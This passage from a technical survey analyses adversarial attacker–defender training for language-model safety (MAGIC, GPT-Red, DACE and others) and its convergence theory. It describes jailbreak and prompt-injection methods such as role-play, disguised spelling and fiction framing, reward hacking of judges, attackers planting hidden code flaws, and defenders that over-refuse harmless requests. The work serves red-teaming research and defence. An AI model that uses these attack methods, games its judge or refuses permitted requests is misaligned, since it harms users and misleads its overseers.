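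EMA doesn't stabilise every update rule. In the GRPO version, the ASR rose from 14.9% to 33.6% on HarmBench and from 22.3% to 55.6% on WildJailbreak when averaged models wrote the texts. This is consistent with DPO being able to learn from another model's texts, which GRPO can't do reliably.

The pointwise judge scores each answer separately instead of comparing two. With this judge, both players' validation rewards rose while the defender became less safe, so choosing a version by its reward curves would have meant choosing the wrong one. Paulus and colleagues attribute this mismatch to reward hacking, in which a model exploits the judge's mistakes.

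### Moving averages and average iterates

Some convergence theorems for convex-concave games cover the average of all iterates, but they don't explain EMA's success because an EMA behaves differently from that average. Suppose the players circle the equilibrium of f = xy once every 628 steps. The equal-weight average of their positions over a full lap is the equilibrium. An EMA with decay rate 0.95 puts 64% of its weight on the last 20 steps, so it also circles the equilibrium, at 98% of the players' distance from it. For neural networks, a short average has the advantage of combining network weights that are close together, which avoids mixing distant solutions such as (1, 1) and (−1, −1) in the two-weight network.

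Training against the averages can make cycling worse. For f = xy with η = 0.01, simultaneous GDA increases the distance from equilibrium by 5% over 1,000 steps. If each player responds to the EMA of its opponent instead, the distance grows about fivefold, because each player reacts to where the other was about 19 steps earlier. Optimistic GDA does the opposite by extrapolating forward from recent gradients.

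Two other methods from earlier sections look more like EMA. The first, Smoothed-AGDA, has a moving centre with exactly the EMA update, but it also pulls the defender towards that centre. AdvGame has no such pull, and its KL penalty is measured against the fixed initial model. The second, Nash-MD, uses a mixture of the current policy and the reference model, for which Paulus and colleagues use EMA as a practical substitute. The average starts at the reference model, but after 100 steps the reference model makes up only 0.6% of it.

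These calculations use the usual meaning of a decay rate. The AdvGame paper's formula, read literally with its value of 0.95, would give 95% of the weight to the newest model. The average would then hardly lag, making the large effect of removing it hard to explain. Under either reading, the theory of average iterates doesn't explain the result. Smoothing out noisy updates is a more plausible explanation, though the ablation doesn't test it separately.

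### Training in turns

MAGIC trains an attacker and a defender in turns, freezing one model while the other takes several GRPO steps. Before the game starts, Wen and colleagues teach the attacker 20 rewriting strategies from worked examples, because an ordinary safety-trained model often refuses to write attacks. The attack success rate against Qwen2.5-7B on WildJailbreak fell from 70.1% to 19.8%.

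These percentages aren't comparable across papers. The original Qwen2.5-7B model, before any of this training, has an ASR of 86% on WildJailbreak in Liu and colleagues' paper but 70% in the other two, which use different judges. Comparisons within a paper are safer, and MAGIC's ablation gives a different picture from the previous two:

| Defender | Harmful answers on WildJailbreak | Harmless lookalikes answered |
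|---|---|---|
| MAGIC with adapting attacker | 19.8% | 96.8% |
| MAGIC with frozen attacker | 12.7% | 91.6% |
| Trained on plain requests, no attacker | 12.7% | 49.6% |

The adapting attacker made the defender more helpful but less safe on this test. On a second set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, the defender complied with 94.5%, compared with 81.2% when the attacker stayed frozen. One reason may be that the frozen attacker already knew the 20 strategies, so it had less to gain from further training. A more cautious defender can also lower its attack success rate without recognising attacks better. An adapting attacker discourages such caution because it earns a reward whenever the defender refuses a harmless request.

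AdvGRPO also alternates between training the attacker and the defender, but it uses conversations of up to K turns. Bullwinkel and colleagues run G separate conversations for each objective and end a conversation early if the harm score passes a threshold. Each objective can therefore supply up to G × K training examples.

The attacker has separate rewards for eliciting harm and for following its assigned strategy, with an optional one for its reasoning. AdvGRPO normalises each reward within its group before combining them. If the harm scores in a group range from 0 to 0.1 and the strategy scores from 0 to 1, the strategy scores would largely determine a plain sum. Normalisation gives both the same spread, so a small increase in harm still affects the total. The defender's rewards for harmlessness and helpfulness are normalised in the same way. This makes theoretical analysis harder because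 the effective weight of each reward changes from group to group, so the players don't follow the gradients of two fixed loss functions.

### Many defenders and an attacker that can test its drafts

GPT-Red mainly concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working, such as an email or a web page. Wallace and colleagues describe each training round as follows:

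1. The system picks a task, a defender, a harmful goal and a place where the attacker may insert text.
2. The attacker tries out drafts on the defender, sees the results and submits one final attack.
3. Automatic checks give the attacker zero reward if the attack breaks the rules, for example by altering material that a real attacker couldn't reach.
4. The defender resumes its task with the attack in place.
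5. The attacker earns a reward if it achieves its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing its original task.
6. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The drafts in step 2 let the attacker adapt without changing its weights, much like PGD's repeated gradient steps on an image. With the same number of queries to the defender, an attacker that refined its drafts in sequence succeeded more often than one that made independent attempts.

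Wallace and colleagues studied the training dynamics in smaller, controlled runs, where the attacker tried to make a defender break its developer's instructions. The attacker's success rate dipped repeatedly, which they explain as the defender learning to resist one approach and the attacker then finding another. More complex attacks appeared later in training. The defender's robustness on held-out tests rose almost without interruption. It rose faster and ended higher than when the defender trained against a frozen attacker, even one that could test its drafts.

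They also tested attacker and defender checkpoints from different points in training against each other, a method known as cross-play. Later attackers were almost always better than earlier ones at breaking any given defender checkpoint. An attacker trained against a fixed defender did well mainly against that defender.

In preliminary runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Using a varied population of defenders discouraged this, because an attack that beats one may fail against another. When an early attacker trained against nine frozen defenders, attacks that beat one didn't always work on the other eight. The attacker had learned to probe each defender for its particular weaknesses, a skill that also transferred outside training. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red later achieved all three assigned goals against an AI-run vending machine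 in OpenAI's office.

### Reading the plots for signs of convergence

The dips in attacker success could come from steady progress or from the cycle between role-play and disguised spelling. The two explanations differ in whether the defender still resists the old attacks after the attacker switches to new ones. The rising held-out robustness suggests that it does, but an average over several kinds of attack can rise even when robustness to one kind falls. For example, if robustness to four kinds rises from 40% to 60% while robustness to a fifth falls from 90% to 60%, the average rises from 50% to 60%.

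Cross-play is better evidence against cycling. In a pure cycle, a table of results for every attacker against every defender would have stripes. For example, a role-play attacker would beat every defender that had just switched to guarding against disguised spelling, whether early or late in training. GPT-Red's later attackers did better against nearly all defender checkpoints, so the attackers were gaining skill during the measured period. A full test for forgetting would also check whether later defenders resist all the earlier attackers.

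If a later attacker does better against a given defender checkpoint, the attacker at that checkpoint wasn't playing a best response, so this kind of progress doesn't show convergence. In a converged run, the last few checkpoints would perform alike, so the last rows and columns of the table would look alike.

Wen and colleagues report something closer to that pattern for MAGIC. They tested attackers and defenders from different stages of training on 320 HarmBench requests. The results flattened, and they concluded that the game had reached an equilibrium. But results can also flatten because the attacker has stopped learning. If 1% of its attacks succeed and the reward varies only with success, 92% of GRPO groups of eight contain no success and give it no learning signal. Attacks from outside the game support this reading. The strongest succeeded against the trained defender on 55% of HarmBench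 goals, so there were much better attacks than the game's stability suggested.

GPT-Red's most striking result has a similar limitation. In one held-out exercise, its attacks succeeded in fewer than 4% of attempts against GPT-5.6, far less often than against earlier models. Because this rate is an average over attempts, it doesn't show how much an attacker would gain by trying repeatedly. Repeated tries would quickly raise the share of scenarios breached if every scenario carried some risk, but not at all if attacks always worked in 4% of scenarios and never in the rest. On other held-out sets, which included GPT-Red's strongest attacks, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over half and 89% of attacks.

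The order of training also favoured the defender. GPT-Red trained against models up to GPT-5.5, and OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks. GPT-Red could still test drafts on GPT-5.6 but had not trained against it. In the worst-case loss Φ, the attacker adapts last, so the 4% is a lower bound on what a newly trained attacker could achieve. Wallace and colleagues plan to train stronger attackers against their more robust models, which would give a better estimate.

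## Attack collapse, forgetting and training against past opponents

A defender can forget how to resist attacks that have dropped out of its training data. Training against a record of past opponents is an old remedy from game theory, with proofs of convergence.

### Three attacks and three defences

Suppose the attacker can use role-play, disguised spelling or translation into a rare language, and the defender can concentrate on defending against one of the three. The table gives the attack success rate for each pairing.

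| Defence against | Role-play | Disguised spelling | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Disguised spelling | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Translation | 100% | 50% | 0% |

This game is a version of rock-paper-scissors. In its only equilibrium, both players choose each option with equal probability, and attacks succeed half the time. If the defender always used the same defence, the best attack against it would succeed every time.

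If the players take turns responding to each other's latest choice, they never reach that equilibrium. The defender guards against role-play, so the attacker switches to disguised spelling. The defender follows, the attacker switches to translation, and eventually both return to their starting choices. The success rate rises to 100% after each attacker move and falls to 0% after each defender move.

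Over a full cycle, each player uses every option equally often, which matches the equilibrium only because the table is symmetric. If translation worked just 80% of the time against the spelling defence, the players would still cycle in the same way, but using every option equally often would no longer be the equilibrium.

### Fictitious play

In fictitious play, which Brown introduced in 1951, both players repeat three steps:

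1. Count how often the opponent has used each option so far.
2. Choose the best response to those frequencies, as if the opponent were drawing at random from its own past.
3. Add both players' new choices to the record.

For neural networks, this means training against opponents drawn at random from stored checkpoints.

Suppose the attacker starts with role-play and the defender with the spelling defence, and each player keeps its current choice when options tie. Both switch after one round, then after another 3, 6, 9 and 12 rounds, and so on. The switching never stops, but the record approaches an even mixture. The record's exploitability is 8 percentage points after 109 rounds, 2.7 after 976 and 0.8 after about 10,000. The success rate is exactly 50% in every round because the players switch at the same time, so a reward curve would be flat from the first round, long before the record was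 close to equilibrium.

Robinson proved in 1951 that the record converges to equilibrium in every finite zero-sum game, and in 1959 Karlin conjectured that exploitability always shrinks at least as fast as 1/√t, where t is the number of rounds. The example converges at this rate, so a tenfold reduction in exploitability takes a hundred times as many rounds. In 2014 Daskalakis and Pan found games that converge more slowly, but only when ties are broken in the least helpful way. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) gives a ten-option game that converges at a rate of only t^(−1/3) and has no ties after the first round, so its slow convergence doesn't depend on how ties are broken.

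Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026) show in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* that no universal rate of this kind exists. For every whole number k ≥ 2, they construct a game with (k + 1)² − 5 options per player in which exploitability shrinks in proportion to t^(−1/k), again without ties after the first round. With k = 8, each player has 76 options, and reducing exploitability tenfold takes 100 million times as many rounds. The proof has been checked in Lean.

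The example shows how such rates arise. The first n switches take about 1.5n² rounds, while the total that a player could have gained by using its best single option throughout grows only in proportion to n. The gain per round is therefore of order 1/n, or 1/√t after t rounds. The new construction places a slow game inside a larger one. Play follows a long stretch of the smaller game's cycle, and then the extra options restore the relative scores so that another long stretch can begin. Each added layer makes the total gain grow faster, from t^(1/2) to t^(2/3), then t^(3/4) and so on.

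The worst-case rate for a given number of options n is still unknown. The new games give an exponent of about 1/√n, while the general upper bound, which goes back to Robinson, allows one as small as 1/(2n − 2). There is also no general test for which games satisfy Karlin's rate. *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) lists diagonal games and generalised rock-paper-scissors among the proven cases, and states that a continuous-time version converges at the faster rate of 1/T.

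All these results require exact best responses. Even in the three-option example, getting within 3 percentage points took nearly a thousand best responses, and for language models each one would be a separate training run. The guarantee also covers only zero-sum games, so it may not hold once helpfulness and coherence rewards make the game general-sum.

### Double oracle

The double oracle algorithm, which McMahan and colleagues introduced in 2003, makes better use of each best response:

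1. Start with a few options for each player.
2. Solve the game restricted to those options exactly.
3. For each player, find the best response to the opponent's mixture among all options, including those not yet in the game.
4. If neither player gains, stop. Otherwise, add the new responses and return to step 2.

In the example, starting from role-play and the defence against it, the algorithm proceeds as follows:

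| Round | Defences in the game | Attacks in the game | Success rate at its equilibrium | New option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | role-play | role-play | 0% | spelling attack |
| 2 | role-play | role-play, spelling | 100% | spelling defence |
| 3 | role-play, spelling | role-play, spelling | 33% | translation attack |
| 4 | role-play, spelling | all three | 67% | translation defence |
| 5 | all three | all three | 50% | none |

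Every round except the last adds at least one option, so the algorithm must reach an exact equilibrium of any finite zero-sum game. It saves work when the equilibrium uses only a small share of the options. But according to *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (2024), the plain version can take exponentially many rounds on some games with hidden information. Variants designed for multi-turn games need a number of rounds that is polynomial in the size of the game, but for conversations that size is enormous.

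Step 3 is the more immediate obstacle. An exact best response to a mixture of defenders would be the most harmful prompt among all possible texts, and no known method can find it. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, use reinforcement learning to find an approximate response and play the policies against each other to estimate the table. If each side already has n policies, adding one to each takes two training runs and 2n + 1 new matchups.

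The stopping test is weaker when best responses are only approximate. If each player's trained response scores within e of the best response and neither player gains by switching to it, exploitability is at most 2e, but e is unknown for language models.

### The Red Teaming Game

Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games*, applied PSRO to conversations between 3-billion-parameter models. In their Red Teaming Game, a judge model scores the toxicity of each answer, and whatever the attacker gains over the conversation, the defender loses. Their solver starts with one attacker and one defender and repeats these steps:

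1. Train a new attacker by reinforcement learning against defenders drawn from the current mixture, and a new defender in the same way.
2. Add both to the populations and play the new pairings to complete a table of toxicity scores.
3. Solve the table to get new mixtures.

New attackers also earn a bonus for writing texts that differ in meaning from those of earlier attackers. The bonus discourages them from concentrating on a few topics. In an example from Ma and colleagues, an attacker trained against a fixed defender asked about stealing in 55% of its prompts and about killing in 23%.

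They prove convergence to an approximate Nash equilibrium, but under conditions the experiments may not meet. The bonus has to fade to zero, and the trained responses have to approach exact best responses, which reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee. The theorem also describes players that move towards each new response in shrinking steps, whereas the published algorithm recomputes the mixtures from the whole table.

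The result is a mixture of defenders, so a developer would have to draw one at random for each conversation. Using only one of them can void the guarantee. In the three-attack game, it would raise the worst-case attack success rate from 50% to 100%.

### Attackers that narrow as they improve

When the defender is fixed, average harm is linear in the attacker's probabilities, so some single attack is always a best response. An attacker rewarded only for harm, with little or no KL penalty, therefore gains little or nothing by varying its attacks. At equilibrium it may mix several attacks, but only because the defender's strategy makes them equally effective.

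Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured this narrowing in three runs that paired a 14-billion-parameter Qwen attacker with a smaller Phi defender. The attacker was rewarded only for successful attacks. Each run had 24 attacker updates and 12 defender updates. Diversity was the average distance in meaning between eight attacks on the same request, relative to the untrained attacker's average. By the end, it had fallen to 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63. Meanwhile, the share of requests for which the first attack succeeded against the original defender rose from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%.

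The timing of the final measurement makes these figures look more certain than they are. Tava's criterion required the whole confidence interval for diversity to lie below 0.75, and the checks after 4 and 8 rounds did not meet it. Before deciding to stop after round 12, Tava had seen that the intervals at the 22nd attacker update were below 0.75 in all three runs. Diversity also fluctuated, and in one run it recovered from 0.66 to 0.83 within two updates. Part of the decline came from longer attacks, which tend to score as more alike. Comparing attacks of similar length raised the final figures to about 0.7.

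Attack styles also shifted toward hypothetical framing, such as presenting a request as fiction, which grew from 14% of successful attacks early in training to 63% at the end. But in one run, successful attacks still fell into four styles, so they had not collapsed onto a single one. Tava did not train an attacker against a frozen defender for comparison, so the experiment can't separate the effect of co-training from that of reinforcement learning alone. It also doesn't show cycling. Success against the current defender rose from about 4% to 40% during training, which suggests that the defender never caught up with the methods the attacker used most.

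A defender trained on a narrow set of attacks can fail against others. *CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) trained one defender on attacks from PAIR, which rewrites a prompt repeatedly until it works, and another on attacks that its own attacker discovered by reinforcement learning. It scored harmful answers from 0 to 1 by how convincing and specific they were, and refusals as 0. On one set of requests, the first defender cut the score under PAIR by 87% but did no better than the original model under persuasion-based attacks. The second cut the score by 28% under PAIR and by 49% under persuasion-based attacks.

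### When success rises and quality falls

CHASE's attacker and defender then trained for two more rounds:

| Measure | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's success rate | 51% | 62% | 76% |
| Convincingness of the harmful answers (1 to 5) | 4.79 | 2.83 | 2.38 |
| Attacker's harm score (0 to 1) | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Harm score under five outside attacks | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.12 |

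The attacker seems to be winning by success rate but losing by the other measures. The success rate counts every answer that is not a refusal, however vague, while a poor answer gets a low harm score. Success rates alone would not have shown the defender's progress.

Markasserithodi and colleagues interpret the shrinking improvements in the last row as a sign of convergence. Three rounds are weak evidence for that, and improvements must shrink eventually because the score can't fall below zero. The attacker's success rate was also still rising, gaining 14 points in the last round. After the first round, the defender answered only 44% of a set of safe prompts that resemble harmful ones, so some of its robustness came from refusing too much.

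### A coverage reward and a replay pool

*DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, November 2026) extends MAGIC, the system from the previous section that trains an attacker and a defender in turns. *DACE* sorts attacks into a grid of 12 types of harm and 10 attack styles. It defines attack collapse as the entropy of attacks over the 120 cells falling below a chosen fraction of log 120, the entropy when attacks are spread evenly.

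For forgetting, they take the attacks that worked at an earlier step t₀ and measure

F(t₀, t) = average of [ success rate at step t − success rate at step t₀ ].

The defender has forgotten if F exceeds a small tolerance. This definition misses the most familiar kind of forgetting. Suppose role-play always works at step 100, never at step 200 and always again at step 300. Then F(100, 300) is zero, although the defender has lost everything it learned about role-play. F should instead compare the success rate at step 300 with the lowest rate since step 100.

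The coverage reward encourages the attacker to use neglected cells. It equals the increase in entropy from adding an attack to the archive, divided by the largest increase any single attack could produce. The division keeps the reward from shrinking as the archive grows. If the archive has only two cells, with nine attacks in one and one in the other, a new attack in the emptier cell receives a reward of 1 and a new attack in the fuller cell receives 0. A failed attack receives half the reward it would have received if it had succeeded.

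The defender trains on a mixture of new attacks and old ones from a replay pool. Each stored attack has a count s of successes and a count f of failures, starting at s = 1 and f = 0. Its estimated threat is

(1 + s)/(2 + s + f).

To choose attacks for replay, the system draws a random value for each attack from a distribution around this estimate and takes the highest. It therefore replays dangerous attacks often and occasionally tests those with uncertain estimates. Both counts shrink by 10% each round, so old evidence gradually loses weight.

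Unlike fictitious play, which never drops an opponent from its record, DACE removes an attack when the estimate falls below 0.45 and the counts add up to more than 2. If each replay adds one count, two refusals in consecutive rounds are enough to remove it. The defender could then lose its resistance to that attack, and replays from the pool would not reveal the loss unless the attacker found the attack again.

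The ablations, each from a single run with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, separate the two mechanisms:

| Version | Grid cells in use at the end | Attacks from step 100 that beat the final defender | Harmful answers on WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full DACE | 100% | 7.3% | 6.8% |
| No coverage reward | 34.7% | 9.4% | 15.0% |
| No replay pool | 99.1% | 24.5% | 16.0% |

Without the replay pool, old attacks also succeeded more often than recent ones (24.5% for attacks from step 100 and 12.8% for those from step 300). Forgetting would produce this pattern, but the defender may never have learned to resist some of the older attacks. In the full version, old and recent attacks succeeded at nearly the same rate.

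The 6.8% in the last column comes from the judge that also supplied the training reward. The rate was 25.7% under each of two other judges. DACE still beat MAGIC in 22 of 24 comparisons under those judges, so its advantage over MAGIC is more credible than its near-zero failure rates. An attacker that spread its requests over several turns, with ten strategies per goal, still succeeded for 79% of goals against DACE, compared with 85% against MAGIC.

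*Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps a record of past attacks outside the models' weights. When a prompt arrives, a small defence model retrieves the two most similar past attacks and uses them to write a safety instruction for the main model. Further training can't erase an attack from this record, although the defence model may still fail to use it well. The attacker draws on a library of techniques, which developers can extend once the attacker stops finding new weaknesses.

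### Populations of attackers and defenders

In *Peer Pressure*, Pahwa, Ge and colleagues (2026) train four attackers and four defenders together. Each is a small set of trainable weights on top of the same frozen model. An attacker edits real software so that it works as intended but contains a hidden security flaw, and the defenders review the change. An automatic test builds and runs the software and tries to exploit the flaw, so the attacker can't earn a reward by fooling a judge model about whether the flaw is real.

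The system compares each model's reward with that of a peer facing the same task and opponents, which removes differences due to task difficulty. Every 50 rounds, it replaces the weakest model with a modified copy of a survivor or a combination of two survivors. Models that differ from their peers get extra credit in this selection.

Training a population helped modestly on four unfamiliar applications. Its best defender reached a balanced accuracy of 64.8%, compared with 61.4% for a defender trained alongside a single attacker and 60.8% for one trained against a frozen attacker. Guessing would give 50%. Removing both the replacement of weak models and the credit for being different lowered accuracy by 1.2 points and reduced the variety of attack strategies. In a separate jailbreak experiment, attacks succeeded 4.6% of the time against the population's defender and 8.2% of the time against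 the defender from a single pair.

Pahwa and colleagues don't keep replaced models, so their four current models are not a record of past opponents. They also deploy only the highest-rated defender, so the guarantees for mixtures don't apply. They derive a formula for how much the comparison with peers reduces noise in the training signal, but state that it isn't a convergence result.

| Method | Opponents in training | Convergence result |
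|---|---|---|
| Fictitious play | the whole record | proved for finite zero-sum games with exact best responses |
| Double oracle | equilibrium mixture of stored policies | proved under the same conditions, in finitely many rounds |
| Red Teaming Game solver | mixture of trained policies | proved only if response errors and the diversity bonus vanish |
| DACE | latest attacker plus replayed attacks | none; a heuristic |
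| Peer Pressure | current population of four | none; a heuristic |

### Telling progress from cycling

A cross-play table has stripes if the players are cycling. In the three-attack game, a spelling attacker scores 100%, 0%, 50%, 100%, 0% and 50% against six successive defenders. In DACE's table, by contrast, later attackers and later defenders both did better against every fixed opponent. However, each attacker beat the defender from its own round on only 1.6% to 3.4% of requests, or 5 to 11 out of 320. Much of the pattern therefore depends on a few prompts.

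Testing against a frozen opponent takes less computation and can reveal progress that the training curve doesn't show. In Peer Pressure, the attackers evaded the current defenders about 14% of the time throughout training because both sides improved at about the same pace. Against the original defenders, the attackers' evasion rate rose from 19% to 37%, while the defenders' accuracy against the original attackers rose from 62% to 89%. Results against a single frozen opponent can be misleading, though, because they reveal only the weaknesses that opponent can exploit. Testing at regular intervals can also mislead. In the three-attack cycle, testing every third defender against the same attacker would give the same score each time, so the run would appear to have converged.

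To test directly for forgetting, the developer saves successful attacks and replays them against every later checkpoint, measuring their success rate. If the rate falls and then rises again, the defender has lost something it had learned. The lowest of several noisy measurements tends to be too low, so the developer should measure that checkpoint again before calculating the rise. Replay can still miss a slight variant of an old attack, and the attacker in the Go experiments won again by using such a variant.

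A developer can freeze the final defender and train a new attacker against it to find weaknesses that no past attack exposed. The attacker from the original run is a poor substitute if it has collapsed. By step 300, MAGIC's attacker succeeded on only 14% of requests against four unfamiliar models, compared with 33% for an untrained attacker. Yu and colleagues also measured success rates against MAGIC's own defender, which were 3.8% for MAGIC's attacker, 10.5% for the untrained one and 16.3% for DACE's. MAGIC's attacker could therefore have done better by reverting to its untrained state, which is further evidence that the pair had not reached an equilibrium.

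DACE's own pair has the same problem. Its trained attacker succeeded on 5.3% of requests against its defender, while the untrained attacker succeeded on 10.3%. Yu and colleagues take the low rate as evidence of a strong defence. They may be right, but the untrained attacker's higher rate means that the trained one was not playing a best response. Part of the gap may have arisen because the test used MAGIC's instructions instead of those DACE's attacker had trained with, and because that attacker had also been rewarded for coverage.

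*DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) keeps a growing pool of attack strategies, combines them and adapts after each refusal. It was built by a different team from the defenders it was tested on, which were the released models from MAGIC and another system that trains both attacker and defender. Against them, it succeeded on more than 92% of harmful requests, where a request counted as a success if any attempt worked.
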